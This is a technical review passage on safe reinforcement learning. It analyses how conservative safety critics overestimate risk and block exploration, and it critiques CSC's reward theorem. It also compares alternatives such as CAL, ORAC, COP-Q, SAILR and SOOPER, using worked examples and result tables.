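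In every test with a Lagrangian baseline and a clear result, the winning method did more than make the critic more cautious. Chen and colleagues added a second policy, as did Thananjeyan and colleagues, and CDMPO changed the critic's whole form. The tests of CSC's own rule either lack a Lagrangian baseline or don't quantify the comparison.

### The Lagrangian baselines of 2026

All of these results are from 2022 or earlier, and Lagrangian methods are now stronger baselines than their age might suggest. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark built for fast simulation, the Lagrangian version of PPO was safe in a larger share of environments than any other baseline. It was also the only one to meet every cost limit on the second and third levels. The improved multiplier from Stooke and colleagues gave slightly higher reward but enforced safety less strictly.

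These results are for agents that had finished a long training run, which on the first level took 500 million steps, as many as in a million of CSC's episodes. The results are consistent with the claim that CSC becomes safe sooner, but they make it unlikely that a conservative critic is necessary for a safe final policy, at least when the agent can train first in simulation, where failures are acceptable.

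Recent comparisons often leave out CSC. *CSPO* (2026) tests a new method against eleven others on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses seven constrained baselines on four such tasks. Both include the Lagrangian version of PPO but not CSC. *COP-Q* (2026) compares against SAC-Lag with conservative cost critics, but those critics don't use CSC's training rule. The closest test is Bethell and colleagues' comparison of an ordinary critic with a conservative one.

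CSC may be hard to include in these benchmarks partly because they define harm differently. *CRAX* counts an agent as safe if its cost stays below 25, so an agent can touch many hazards and still pass. In CSC's main tests, a single failure ends the episode, so the total cost can never exceed 1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, ran into the same mismatch when they adapted Recovery RL to simulated driving. Their agents found it practically impossible to learn to drive when episodes ended at the first cost signal, so they let the episodes continue. They kept the critic's original formula, which still treats the first violation as the end of the episode.

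## What does overestimating risk cost in exploration and reward?

A robot that underestimates the risk of a step eventually takes the step, falls, and corrects the estimate. But if the critic rates a safe step as dangerous, the filter rejects it, no outcome enters the replay buffer, and the estimate stays wrong.

### A safe shortcut that the robot never takes

Suppose a passage along the wall leads to the door faster than the usual detour, and both carry a 1% risk of a fall. The robot has never used the passage, but its policy proposes it in 5% of crossings. Because the buffer holds no record of the passage, CSC's training rule pushes the passage's estimated risk in a table-based critic up to the cap of 1. A veto with a threshold of 0.1 then rejects the passage every time. After 10,000 crossings, neither the safety critic nor the reward critic has any data on the passage, so training never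 reveals that it is faster.

The robot can escape this trap more easily if it has sometimes used the passage. The estimate is then 0.01 + α(π/π_b − 1). With α = 0.05 and a buffer share π_b of 1%, the veto allows the passage as long as the policy's proposal rate π is at most 2.8%. Once data collected at that rate have replaced the old buffer, the limit rises to 7.8%, and further refreshes raise it to 22% and then 61%. Four refreshes are therefore enough to make the passage the main route. At the α of 0.5 that CSC uses, each refresh multiplies the limit by only 1.18, and the passage's share of the buffer takes 24 refreshes to pass 50%.

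A policy that changes faster than this can no longer use the passage at all. If the policy's share jumps from 1% to 20%, the estimate (at α = 0.05) rises to 0.96 and the veto blocks the passage. The passage's share of the buffer then shrinks as data from the detour arrive, which raises the estimate further.

When CSC falls back to the least risky of 100 sampled actions, the robot keeps moving but rarely takes the passage. It does so only if all 100 samples are actions that enter the passage. This has a 0.6% chance of happening if the policy picks such an action 95% of the time, and a 37% chance if it does so 99% of the time.

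The overestimate also disappears if the policy goes back to proposing the passage 1% of the time, because the ratio returns to 1, but by then the policy no longer favours the passage. If the robot has never used the passage, an estimate stored in a table doesn't recover even then, because an action absent from both the policy and the buffer keeps its old estimate. A neural network might lower the estimate by generalising from similar steps.

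A designer could instead reduce α over time. In the example with a jump to 20%, the veto would no longer block the passage once α fell below about 0.005. This would keep the caution for the early episodes, when the critic has little training data, and remove it later. But the robot would lose protection if its policy changed sharply late in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe no such decay.

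### CSC's theorem about reward

Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the safety constraint slows learning only mildly. Their Theorem 2 limits how far the policy's return after T updates, V(T), can lie below the best return, V*:

V* − V(T) ≤ log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + K · (sum of λ over the T updates)/(ηT)

K ≤ (1 − χ) + 4√(2δ)γ/(1−γ)²

|A| is the number of possible actions and η is the policy's learning rate. The terms without K come from an earlier analysis of unconstrained learning, and they shrink as training continues. The constraint adds the term with K, and K can be as large as 5,600 at CSC's published settings.

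For that term to shrink too, the sum of the λ values must grow more slowly than T. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that the sum is bounded because λ strictly decreases. But a working multiplier doesn't generally decrease strictly, and even if it did, the sum could still grow without bound. For example, if λ falls at every update from 0.2 towards 0.1, the sum grows by more than 0.1 each time, so the last term never drops below 0.1K/η, however long the robot trains.

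Another step of the proof compares the average cost advantage over the best policy's actions with the average over the current policy's actions. Each average is at most b, and the proof uses this to bound their difference by 2b. That is wrong, because a number with only an upper bound can still be very negative. With b = 0.03, the averages could be 0.03 and −5, which differ by 5.03.

By definition, the average advantage of the current policy's own actions is 0. The average advantage of the best policy's actions, divided by 1−γ, equals the best policy's discounted failure rate minus the current policy's. If the best policy meets the limit, this difference is at most χ, which is 0.03.

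That holds for an accurate critic. A conservative critic adds its overestimate for the best policy's actions, also divided by 1−γ, so more overestimation allows a larger loss of reward, as the shortcut example would suggest. In the published proof, however, the overestimate has the opposite sign. The coefficient contains −2Δ/(1−γ), so the bound on lost reward shrinks as Δ grows.

The printed K hides this. Inserting the Δ that the paper requires gives

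K ≤ 2 − χ − 4√(2δ)γ/(1−γ)²,

with a minus sign where the paper has a plus. K is then about −5,600, and with enough training the bound on V* − V(T) becomes negative. The robot would have to earn more than the best possible return. Bharadhwaj and colleagues notice in an appendix that the term can be negative, and take it to mean that learning may be faster with the constraint than without it. They add that if Δ were much larger, "we would no longer have a practical algorithm", because the filter would halt execution.

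The proof also assumes that the return never falls from one update to the next. But raising λ is supposed to give up some reward for safety, so the return should sometimes fall.

Even the theorem's apparent link between stricter failure limits and slower learning is an artefact of its proof. The link appears in K as the term 1 − χ, and it arises because the proof replaces 2χ with the larger quantity 2 − χ. Before that replacement, a stricter limit makes the coefficient smaller. Stricter limits did slow the growth of reward in CSC's tests, but the evidence for that effect is only experimental.

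### When the filter would override the best policy

Wagener and colleagues prove a more useful inequality for SAILR, the method in which a backup policy takes over when a proposed action looks too risky:

lost return ≤ (2/(1−γ)) · P + optimisation error

P is the probability that the filter would override the best policy at some point in an episode, with later overrides counting less. At γ = 0.99, an override after 100 steps counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. The optimisation error is how far the learning algorithm falls short of the best result it could reach with the filter in place.

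SAILR treats an override as the end of the episode and applies a penalty of 1. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, an override can reduce the return by at most that penalty plus all later rewards, which add up to at most 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this total is 101, but the bound uses the larger factor 2/(1−γ), which is 200. If P is 5%, the robot can therefore lose up to about 5 of a possible 100 in return by the tighter figure, or 10 by the looser one.

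The inequality describes a worst case. In the shortcut example, the filter overrides the best policy in every crossing, so P is close to 1 and the inequality would hold even if the robot lost all of its reward. The robot actually loses only the difference in reward between the passage and the detour.

Overestimation increases the loss by raising P, but the effect depends on what the filter checks. SAILR checks how much risk the proposed action adds over the backup, so if the critic adds 0.2 to both estimates, the comparison is unchanged and the robot can explore as before. The action with the lowest estimate always passes this check. A filter on total risk, such as CSC's, could reject every action after the same change. For this reason, Wagener and colleagues list CSC among the methods whose rules can be overly conservative where even the backup policy is unsafe.

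Raising SAILR's threshold lowers P but weakens safety. SAILR's bound on the failure probability includes the threshold divided by 1−γ, so at γ = 0.99, each 0.0003 increase in the threshold may add 3 percentage points to the failure probability.

Wagener and colleagues expect any method that overrides actions to lose reward in proportion to P. They prove this only for SAILR, which has a backup policy and ends the training episode when it overrides an action. CSC has no backup policy and continues the episode after an override.

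### Does conservatism flatten the cost estimates?

Overestimation could reduce reward even without a veto. Bethell and colleagues argue that it damages the signal the policy learns from. Their agents use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy algorithm whose policy outputs one action per state. Training shifts that action in the direction that increases the estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost, so the update depends on the slope of the cost estimate rather than its height.

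Suppose a step to the left has an estimated cost of 0.2 and a step to the right 0.6. The slope between the two estimates steers the policy left. If inflation pushes both to a cap of 1, the slope disappears and the policy gets no guidance. Bethell and colleagues believe that conservative critics flatten cost estimates in this way over large regions, blurring the difference between dangerous and merely unfamiliar actions. They add that false cost slopes in safe areas can outweigh the reward, and that a high λ makes nearly every action look unsafe.

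The argument needs either a cap or uneven inflation. Adding 0.3 to both estimates would leave the slope as it was.

A proposed remedy, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), applies more conservatism where the critic is uncertain. For each recorded step, the program computes a score, u, from the critic's gradient, the direction in which that step would change the network's weights. The score is high if few other steps in the batch push the weights in a similar direction. The program then multiplies the step's conservative penalty by log(1+u), and doubles the result if the estimated cost is above the batch average. Because the formula compares each step with a batch that includes the step itself, u cannot exceed 1, so the multiplier, including any doubling, ranges from 0 to about 1.4.

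In the refinement stage that follows, the program picks the most uncertain steps in the batch, averages the costs of each one's nearest neighbours, and trains the critic towards that average while penalising large changes. As printed, the formula averages the neighbours' immediate costs, although the critic is supposed to predict all future cost. Ten steps from a hazard, the immediate costs are all 0 but the future cost may be high, so the refinement would train the critic to rate the place as safe.

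Bethell and colleagues compared the critics' cost maps with a true map on one task, CarGoal2, in which a simulated car drives to a goal among twenty hazards. Lower errors are better:

| Error | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the cost map | 0.58 ± 0.29 | 1.95 ± 1.37 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Contrast between hazards and safe areas | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
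| Spread of the predicted hazards | 2.50 ± 0.67 | 3.02 ± 0.27 | 2.16 ± 0.26 |

The slope errors support the claim that conservatism distorts the learning signal, although the figure for the conservative critic is very uncertain. The 83% reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the ordinary critic. The contrast errors don't fit the claim that the map is flat, because a flat map would separate hazards from safe areas badly, and the conservative critic had the lowest contrast error of the three. Bethell and colleagues attribute its good contrast to uniform inflation, but adding the same amount everywhere would leave the contrast unchanged. The conservative critic's map may instead have had steep slopes in the wrong places.

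### Reward and cost in six tasks

Bethell and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times on six simulated tasks. In four, a car had to reach a goal or press the correct button while avoiding hazards. In the other two, a robot arm had to reach a point without moving too fast or too jerkily, and a half-cheetah had to run below a speed limit. The cost at each step was a graded amount.

The full version of the study also describes an action filter, which the three-page abstract in the conference proceedings omits. If the proposed action's estimated cost exceeds 0.3, the program adds random noise to create alternatives and executes the one with the lowest estimate. The published settings list this threshold for the safety critics in general, so the comparison seems to test the critic's effect through both the filter and the policy update.

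These are the average reward and cost per episode during training, with reward first:

| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
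| FetchReach (5) | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

In the conference abstract, Bethell and colleagues write that conservative critics lower costs further than ordinary ones but often degrade performance. The table does not show this pattern in any of the six tasks. Compared with the ordinary critic, the conservative one had higher reward in four tasks and higher cost in four. In the two tasks where it lowered cost, it also raised reward. The largest gap in reward was in CarButton2, where the conservative critic had higher reward (6.45 against 2.48) and higher cost (6.49 against 4.04), the opposite of the claimed pattern. But the runs varied so much that this gap in reward is about the size of its standard error.

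After training, Bethell and colleagues ran each agent for ten more episodes:

| Task (cost limit) | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 7.57 / 4.80 | 7.21 / 2.00 | 7.19 / 0.70 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 11.48 / 31.20 | 9.44 / 27.00 | 9.48 / 20.20 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 2.63 / 0.00 | 3.96 / 7.90 | 6.41 / 15.90 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 0.11 / 0.00 | 6.33 / 14.10 | 8.51 / 13.60 |
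| FetchReach (5) | 4.81 / 3.12 | 4.78 / 2.98 | 4.78 / 2.45 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 6.91 / 0.50 | 8.66 / 16.00 | 5.44 / 0.20 |

In this study, the expected trade-off appeared in three tasks (CarGoal1, CarGoal2 and FetchReach). In the other three, the agent with the conservative critic had both more reward and more cost. The most cautious agent had an ordinary critic. In CarButton2, it never touched a hazard but also never pressed the right button, while the agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 80% of its episodes and the one with USC in all of them. A high λ or a poor estimate may therefore cause excessive avoidance even when the critic doesn't deliberately overestimate risk.

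USC had the best overall balance of the three, with lower cost than the conservative critic in five of the six tasks, both during and after training. But it kept its average training cost within the limit in only two tasks, and it took up to twice as long to train. The paper's headline reduction of about 40% in violations matches a comparison with plain DDPG, which ignores cost (6.01 against 9.50 in CarButton1). Removing the refinement stage raised the training cost in all six tasks, which is surprising if refinement teaches the critic to expect only immediate costs.

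It is also unclear how conservative these critics were. The settings list an unexplained α of 0.001. If this is the conservatism weight, it is 500 times smaller than CSC's. The sign of USC's penalty is a bigger problem. As printed in both versions of the study, it would make untried actions look safer. If the experiments used that sign, USC's advantage came from optimism about untried actions rather than better-targeted caution. The released code would show which sign they used. The baseline probably had the intended sign, because Bethell and colleagues describe its cost map as inflated throughout.

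### Restraining the overestimate

Some researchers treat overestimated cost as the error to prevent. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, describe an algorithm called SMPO that has no multiplier λ. It scales each reward by a weight that depends on C, the cost so far in the episode plus the critic's estimate of the cost to come. With their settings, the weight is almost exactly

1 − 3^(C − 25),

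where 25 is the cost limit. The weight is 0.996 at C = 20, 0.67 at C = 24, 0 at the limit and −8 at C = 27. A modest overestimate near the limit can therefore turn a reward into a heavy penalty.

Zhang and Guo clip the critic's estimate to between 0 and the cost limit, so that at the start of an episode even an extreme estimate can cancel the reward but not reverse it. They also add a penalty of 0.1 times the squared estimate to the critic's loss. In a table-based critic, this divides every estimate by 1.1. Because the division repeats at each step of the Bellman update, the effective discount factor falls from 0.99 to 0.9. If the robot incurred a constant cost per step, the correct estimate would be 100 times that cost, but the penalised critic would settle at about 9 times. The penalty therefore prevents overestimation by making the critic underestimate heavily. SMPO can tolerate this to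 some extent because C also includes the cost already incurred.

The algorithm also loosens the cost limit early in training, starting it at 50 and lowering it steadily to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps. Zhang and Guo want the agent to explore before it settles in a safe region, and to avoid heavy penalties from a critic that is still inaccurate. Reducing α over time does the opposite, making the agent most careful at the start. The looser limit permits almost 19,000 extra units of cost over about 1,500 episodes, which may be acceptable if a unit means brushing against a simulated hazard, but not if it means a broken robot.

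Zhang and Guo tested SMPO on six Safety Gym tasks with three runs each. It earned more reward than the Lagrangian version of PPO at a similar cost, close to the limit, though they show the results only as curves. On two tasks, they also tested the method with parts removed. Removing the penalty on large estimates lowered reward for much of training, but reward ended at a similar level. Fixing the limit from the start made reward much lower early on in one task, and in the harder one the agent sometimes failed to learn an effective policy. Early freedom to explore thus seems to have mattered more than penalizing the critic's large estimates, although three runs are few and the study did not include a deliberately conservative critic.

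### Optimistic exploration

Another remedy is to keep the learned policy cautious but collect data more boldly. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) begins with an agent that gets stuck much like the robot with the untried passage. In its maze, a short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present, while a long route always has a cost of 4. The average cost of the agent's worst 5% of outcomes must not exceed 5, so only the long route is acceptable.

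Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), an existing cautious algorithm, often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm overestimating the cost of the long route, but they inferred this from the agent's behaviour and report no measurements of its estimates.

The ORAC algorithm trains several cost critics. When choosing an action to try, it estimates cost as their average minus a multiple of their standard deviation. If two critics estimate the cost of the long route at 7 and 5, the average is 6, which is over the limit. The standard deviation is 1, so with the multiple of 2 used in the maze, the optimistic estimate is 4. ORAC also estimates reward optimistically, by adding a multiple of the disagreement. It then shifts the proposed action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost, within a set distance of the learned policy, which itself stays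 cautious.

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC found the long route | ORAC found the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| 10% | 3 of 10 runs | 8 of 10 runs |

In total, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9 of 20, which is good evidence that bolder exploration can break the loop. McCarthy and colleagues report that ORAC also needed fewer steps on average with the more frequent guard (230,000 against 308,000), but they count each failed run as 500,000 steps. The six successful WCSAC runs in that setting averaged 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC, so optimism made success more likely but not consistently quicker.

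ORAC's gains were smaller on other tasks. On two Safety Gymnasium tasks, each at two levels of caution, its reward differed from WCSAC's by between −0.3 and +1.1, usually within the variation between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use, a Lagrangian agent that ignored rare bad outcomes scored −606 but exceeded the cost limit. WCSAC scored −1,418 and ORAC −1,299, both within the limit. ORAC's optimism therefore recovered about 15% of the reward that WCSAC lost through caution.

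ORAC might not correct the high risk estimate that CSC's training rule gives the untried passage. It detects overestimates through disagreement between critics, but CSC's rule would push every critic's estimate up. If they all reached the cap of 1, they would agree, and the optimistic estimate would also be 1. McCarthy and colleagues also say that ORAC does not guarantee safety while it explores. It is designed to produce a policy that is safe after training, whereas CSC is meant to prevent failures during training.

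COX-Q, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, is designed to limit the cost of optimistic exploration. When the estimated cost is within the limit, it explores for reward alone. When the estimate is over the limit, it shifts the action in a direction that should not reduce reward or increase cost. In either case, it shortens the shift if the average cost estimate would cross the limit. With a limit of 10 and an estimate of 8, a shift that would add 4 is cut in half. If the estimate is over the limit and the shift would raise it, COX-Q makes no shift. It also reduces the largest permitted shift when recent measured costs are too high.

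Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four running tasks with speed limits, five navigation tasks and simulated driving in traffic. They report that it learned from relatively little data, was competitive with other methods on safety in tests, and kept safety violations under control while collecting data.

The control depends on the average cost estimate, so deliberate inflation could bring the trap back by pushing a safe action's estimate above the limit, which would stop COX-Q from trying it. Underestimates are also a problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not effectively control cost while the critics are unreliable, especially early in training. That is also when a robot that starts without data is most likely to fall.

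## What other ways are there to make a cost estimate cautious, and do they work better?

CSC's training rule doesn't adjust for how much data the critic has. If a step makes up 10% of the buffer and 50% of the policy's choices, an α of 0.05 adds 0.2 to its estimated risk in a table-based critic, whether the robot has taken the step 100 times or 100,000. Other methods try to measure how uncertain a cost estimate is and add a larger margin when it is more uncertain. In tests, they usually break the cost limit less often than methods with ordinary critics, but some become so cautious that they earn little reward. There is hardly any evidence on whether they work better than CSC's rule.

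### Several critics instead of one

A simple way to measure uncertainty is to train several cost critics, an ensemble, on the same data but from different random starting weights. Their estimates tend to be similar for familiar actions and to differ more for actions that the data hardly cover. The program can then use the mean plus k standard deviations, called an upper confidence bound, or simply the highest estimate. Suppose four critics estimate the risk of two steps:

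| | Familiar step | Rare step |
|---|---|---|
| Four estimates | 0.05, 0.06, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| Upper bound, k = 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.079 |
| Upper bound, k = 2 | 0.074 | 0.135 |
| Highest estimate | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The means are equal, but a veto with a threshold of 0.1 would reject the rare step at k = 2 or with the highest estimate, and accept it at k = 0.5. With four critics, the highest estimate always lies between 0.58 and 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so its caution falls between those two settings of k. (COX-Q, by Li and colleagues, instead discards the lowest cost estimates, while ORAC, by McCarthy and colleagues, subtracts the margin when it explores.)

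An ensemble also reduces ordinary noise in the estimates for familiar actions, which CSC's rule does little to correct. In the earlier example of three steps with a true risk of 10% and errors of five percentage points, the lowest estimate from a single critic averages 6.25%. If four critics with independent errors each estimate the risk and their estimates for each step are averaged, the lowest of the three means is 7.9% on average. Adding half a standard deviation of the critics' estimates to each mean raises this to 9.8%, and adding a full one raises it to 11.7%. But there is an 18% chance that all four critics underestimate the risk of the same step. Their standard deviation for that step is then 0, so adding any multiple of it leaves the estimate at 5%.

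### CAL: an upper bound and a faster multiplier

CAL (conservative augmented Lagrangian), the method of Wu and colleagues, adds an upper confidence bound to SAC-Lag, along with a correction that keeps the bound from making the agent too cautious. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of past steps from the replay buffer.
2. Compute the upper bound on cost for the policy's actions. Wu and colleagues used k = 0.5 in all tasks but one, with four critics for running tasks and six for navigation.
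3. Compute a temporary multiplier, λ̃ = max(0, λ + c × (average bound − cost limit)), where c is a fixed positive number.
4. Change the policy to increase the estimated reward minus λ̃ times the bound.
5. Update each cost critic towards the recorded cost plus its own discounted estimate for the next step.
6. Update λ in the usual way, with the average bound as the cost.

The critics' targets in step 5 do not include the margin, so unlike CSC's overestimate, it doesn't build up from one Bellman update to the next.

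The temporary multiplier responds immediately to the current estimate. Suppose the limit is 10, λ is 5 and c is 10. If the bound is 10.3, λ̃ is 8, so the policy update penalises cost more heavily than it would with λ alone. If the bound is 9.8, λ̃ falls to 3, and at 9.4 it is 0, so the update optimises only reward. An ordinary multiplier would still be close to 5 and would keep pushing cost down even though the bound is already below the limit.

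Wu and colleagues argue that this also shrinks the margin, because a steadier policy collects more data around its current behaviour, which brings the critics' estimates there closer together. They prove that the policy and λ settle near a local optimum if c is large enough, although the proof treats training as a continuous process. On the two tasks they plotted, the standard deviation fell towards 0 during training, and the bound approached the true cost.

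In 2024, Wu and colleagues ran SAC-Lag with an upper bound on cost, setting k to 2, on the two tasks where they had shown that ordinary SAC-Lag underestimates cost. The bound was approximately an upper limit on the true cost. In their main tests, they compared CAL with a stronger version of SAC-Lag, which uses the improved multiplier of Stooke and colleagues, and with two other off-policy methods. With limited data, CAL did significantly better than all three on every task, averaged over six runs.

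Part of that lead could have come from extra training, since CAL usually made 20 updates for each step in the environment, far more than most of the baselines. But when Wu and colleagues gave the baselines more updates on two tasks, the baselines earned more reward without becoming safer.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL without the margin (k = 0), a kind of test the CSC paper lacks. CAL then violated the constraint significantly more often, and on two navigation tasks it never reached a policy that satisfied the constraint. This is good evidence that the caution itself made the agent safer, since the rest of the algorithm was the same. A very large k reduced reward. Setting c to 0 caused severe oscillations, so CAL needed a nonzero c as well as the margin.

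CAL also did well outside simulation, on an advertising platform where it set bids for advertisers who each required a minimum return on their spending. The program could update the policy only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of the next best method (226 against 96 in scaled units) and missed the advertisers' targets less often (17.3% against 19.5%).

### Later tests found too much caution

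The results in *COP-Q* are less favourable to CAL. They cover four running robots with speed limits and four navigation tasks. The baselines include SAC-Lag, CAL and SACLag-UCB, which is SAC-Lag with conservative cost critics but without CAL's faster multiplier.

On the running tasks, SAC-Lag exceeded the cost limit with three of the four robots. SACLag-UCB and CAL were safer, but their reward rose more slowly during training, especially with the one-legged hopper and the humanoid. On the navigation tasks, where the limit was 10 per episode, both ended with almost no cost and a much lower return than COP-Q, the new method.

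These tests may have put CAL at a disadvantage, because every off-policy method made only one update per step, and CAL usually makes 20. With fewer updates, its critics may have taken longer to converge, which would have kept its margin wide. Wu and colleagues had found that CAL could match the final reward of good on-policy methods on similar navigation tasks.

COP-Q attributes the low return to these methods being pessimistic about cost and reward separately. Suppose one critic predicts a cost of 6 and a reward of 10 for an action, and another predicts a cost of 2 and a reward of 6. Separate pessimism combines the cost of 6 with the reward of 6, although neither critic predicted that pair. COP-Q measures how the cost and reward estimates vary together. It sets the cost estimate first, then moves the reward estimate towards the value that goes with a high cost.

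With COP-Q, cost ended below or close to the limit on both sets of tasks, and return was higher than with SACLag-UCB or CAL. On three of the four navigation tasks, return was comparable to ORAC's. But the average correlations in navigation were weak, between −0.09 and −0.25, so they may not explain the whole gain. COP-Q's formula also divides a fixed amount of pessimism between cost and reward. At λ = 1 and with no correlation, each margin is 0.71 times what a separate bound with the same multiple would give, so some of the extra return may have come from smaller margins.

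A further test used robots whose episodes ended when they fell. The safety signal combined staying upright with moving forward, so higher values were better, and the reward was a penalty for using energy. "Conservative double-Q" trained two critics to predict both quantities and always used the lower value of each. "Independent double-Q" used a separate pair of critics for each quantity, and "scalarization double-Q" used whichever critic predicted the lower total. The table gives the number of falls in 1,000 test episodes:

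| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative double-Q | 19 ± 14 | 88 ± 31 | 21 ± 12 | 970 ± 11 |
| Independent double-Q | 16 ± 9 | 19 ± 10 | 22 ± 7 | 912 ± 83 |
| Scalarization double-Q | 253 ± 227 | 62 ± 19 | 31 ± 16 | 968 ± 25 |
| COP-Q | 7 ± 6 | 13 ± 6 | 23 ± 13 | 31 ± 22 |

The hopper fell much less often with conservative double-Q than with the scalarized version, but the walker fell more often. With conservative double-Q, the humanoid learned slowly and fell in 97% of episodes. A humanoid that has not learned to walk falls over however cautious its critic is, so pessimism can cause failures when safety depends on a skill the agent has yet to learn.

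### A cautious shield for a frozen policy

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) uses the highest of four cost estimates to adjust a trained policy's choices. Neither the policy nor the critics change after training, so the agent adapts to a new task only through the history of its recent steps, which the networks receive as input.

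At each step, the shield sets a threshold by multiplying the cost budget that remains in the episode by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. An action keeps its full weight if its highest cost estimate is below the threshold. Otherwise, the shield multiplies its weight by e^(−excess), where the excess is the estimate minus the threshold. If the remaining budget is 4 and the factor is 1.25, the threshold is 5. An action with an estimated cost of 4 keeps its full weight, one at 6 keeps 37% of it, and one at 8 keeps 5%. Multiplying the budget by 1.25 or 1.5 cancels some of the caution that comes from using the highest estimate.

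The agent trained with goals and hazards mostly near the centre of the map. In three of the five test tasks, they were mostly near the edges. The other two, with a half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", used new target speeds within the range seen in training. Kwon and colleagues checked whether each cost estimate was at least as large as the next recorded cost plus the discounted estimate for what followed. The table gives the share of steps that passed:

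| Task | Highest of four critics | Mean of four critics |
|---|---|---|
| Grid room | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Point robot | 89.8% | 93.2% |
| Car | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| Half-cheetah | 70.5% | 72.8% |
| Ant | 89.9% | 88.6% |

The highest of the four critics' estimates failed the check on about 10% to 30% of steps, and on two tasks it failed more often than their mean. This can happen because using the highest estimate also raises the later estimate that the current one has to cover. An estimate can also pass the check and still be too low. If all four critics consistently underestimate a hazard, their estimates can pass until the robot reaches the hazard.

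The shield improved the agent's behaviour despite these errors. In the grid room, average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90 and cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87, compared with the same kind of agent without it. In a separate comparison on this task, return was 0.77 and cost was 1.24 with one critic, and 0.90 and 0.92 with four. Cost was 1.36 with two critics, so adding critics did not always help. The half-cheetah's cost fell by 81%, but its return also fell by 39%. On about a fifth of its steps, none of the sampled actions had a low enough cost estimate, and sampling more actions made almost no difference.

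### SOOPER: uncertainty about what happens next

SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to a learned model of the robot's movements. Several neural networks predict the next state after each action, and the program adds a penalty to the cost where their predictions differ.

SOOPER also needs a "prior policy" that is already safe, though it may earn little reward. The designer can train one in a simulator or from recorded data. Before each step, the program adds up the cost so far in the episode, the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, and the uncertainty penalties along the way. If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

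For example, suppose the limit is 10, the robot has already incurred a cost of 4, and the predicted remaining cost is 3. If the uncertainty penalties add 2, the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead. If they add 4, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over.

Wendl and colleagues claim that this rule keeps the expected cost of every episode within the limit during training. The argument has four steps:

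1. At the start, the prior policy is safe under every model that fits the available knowledge.
2. With large enough penalties, the predicted cost is at least as high as the cost under the worst of these models.
3. An action that passes the check therefore leaves enough of the budget, on average, for the prior policy to finish the episode.
4. The same holds at the next step. If the prior policy takes over, it stays in control until the episode ends.

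The guarantee assumes that the robot's movements are smooth functions of its state and action plus random Gaussian noise, and that the true movements lie within the model's confidence range. The claim is that if these assumptions hold, every episode's policy meets the limit with a high probability set by the designer.

However, the third and fourth steps are inconsistent when chance strongly affects the outcome. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk of falling, and a proposed step takes the robot to a ledge half the time and to firm ground otherwise. From the ledge, even the prior policy falls 18% of the time, while on firm ground it never falls. The average is 9%, so the step passes. If the robot lands on firm ground, the check then allows another action with a 9% risk. The overall risk becomes 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 9% = 13.5%, above the limit. The first step passed only because the risk on firm ground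 was low, but the check then lets the robot raise that risk. The excess depends on how much a single random outcome can change the expected cost, so it should be small for a car that moves predictably.

The proof can also require very large penalties. The factor that multiplies the model's uncertainty contains γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. For a robot with four state variables, with the proof's other constants set to 1, an uncertainty of 0.01 at a single step adds about 3 to the estimated cost. When Wendl and colleagues varied this factor in a test with a pole balanced on a cart, larger values consistently kept the robot within the limit, while smaller ones earned more reward.

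In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies with slightly wrong physics and then let the agents continue learning with the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with an ordinary Lagrangian method, another constrained method and SAILR. All four methods started from the same prior policies and used the same kind of learned model. SOOPER's average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks, and no other method that met the limit achieved clearly higher reward.

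Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's return, and its average cost stayed within the limit during training.

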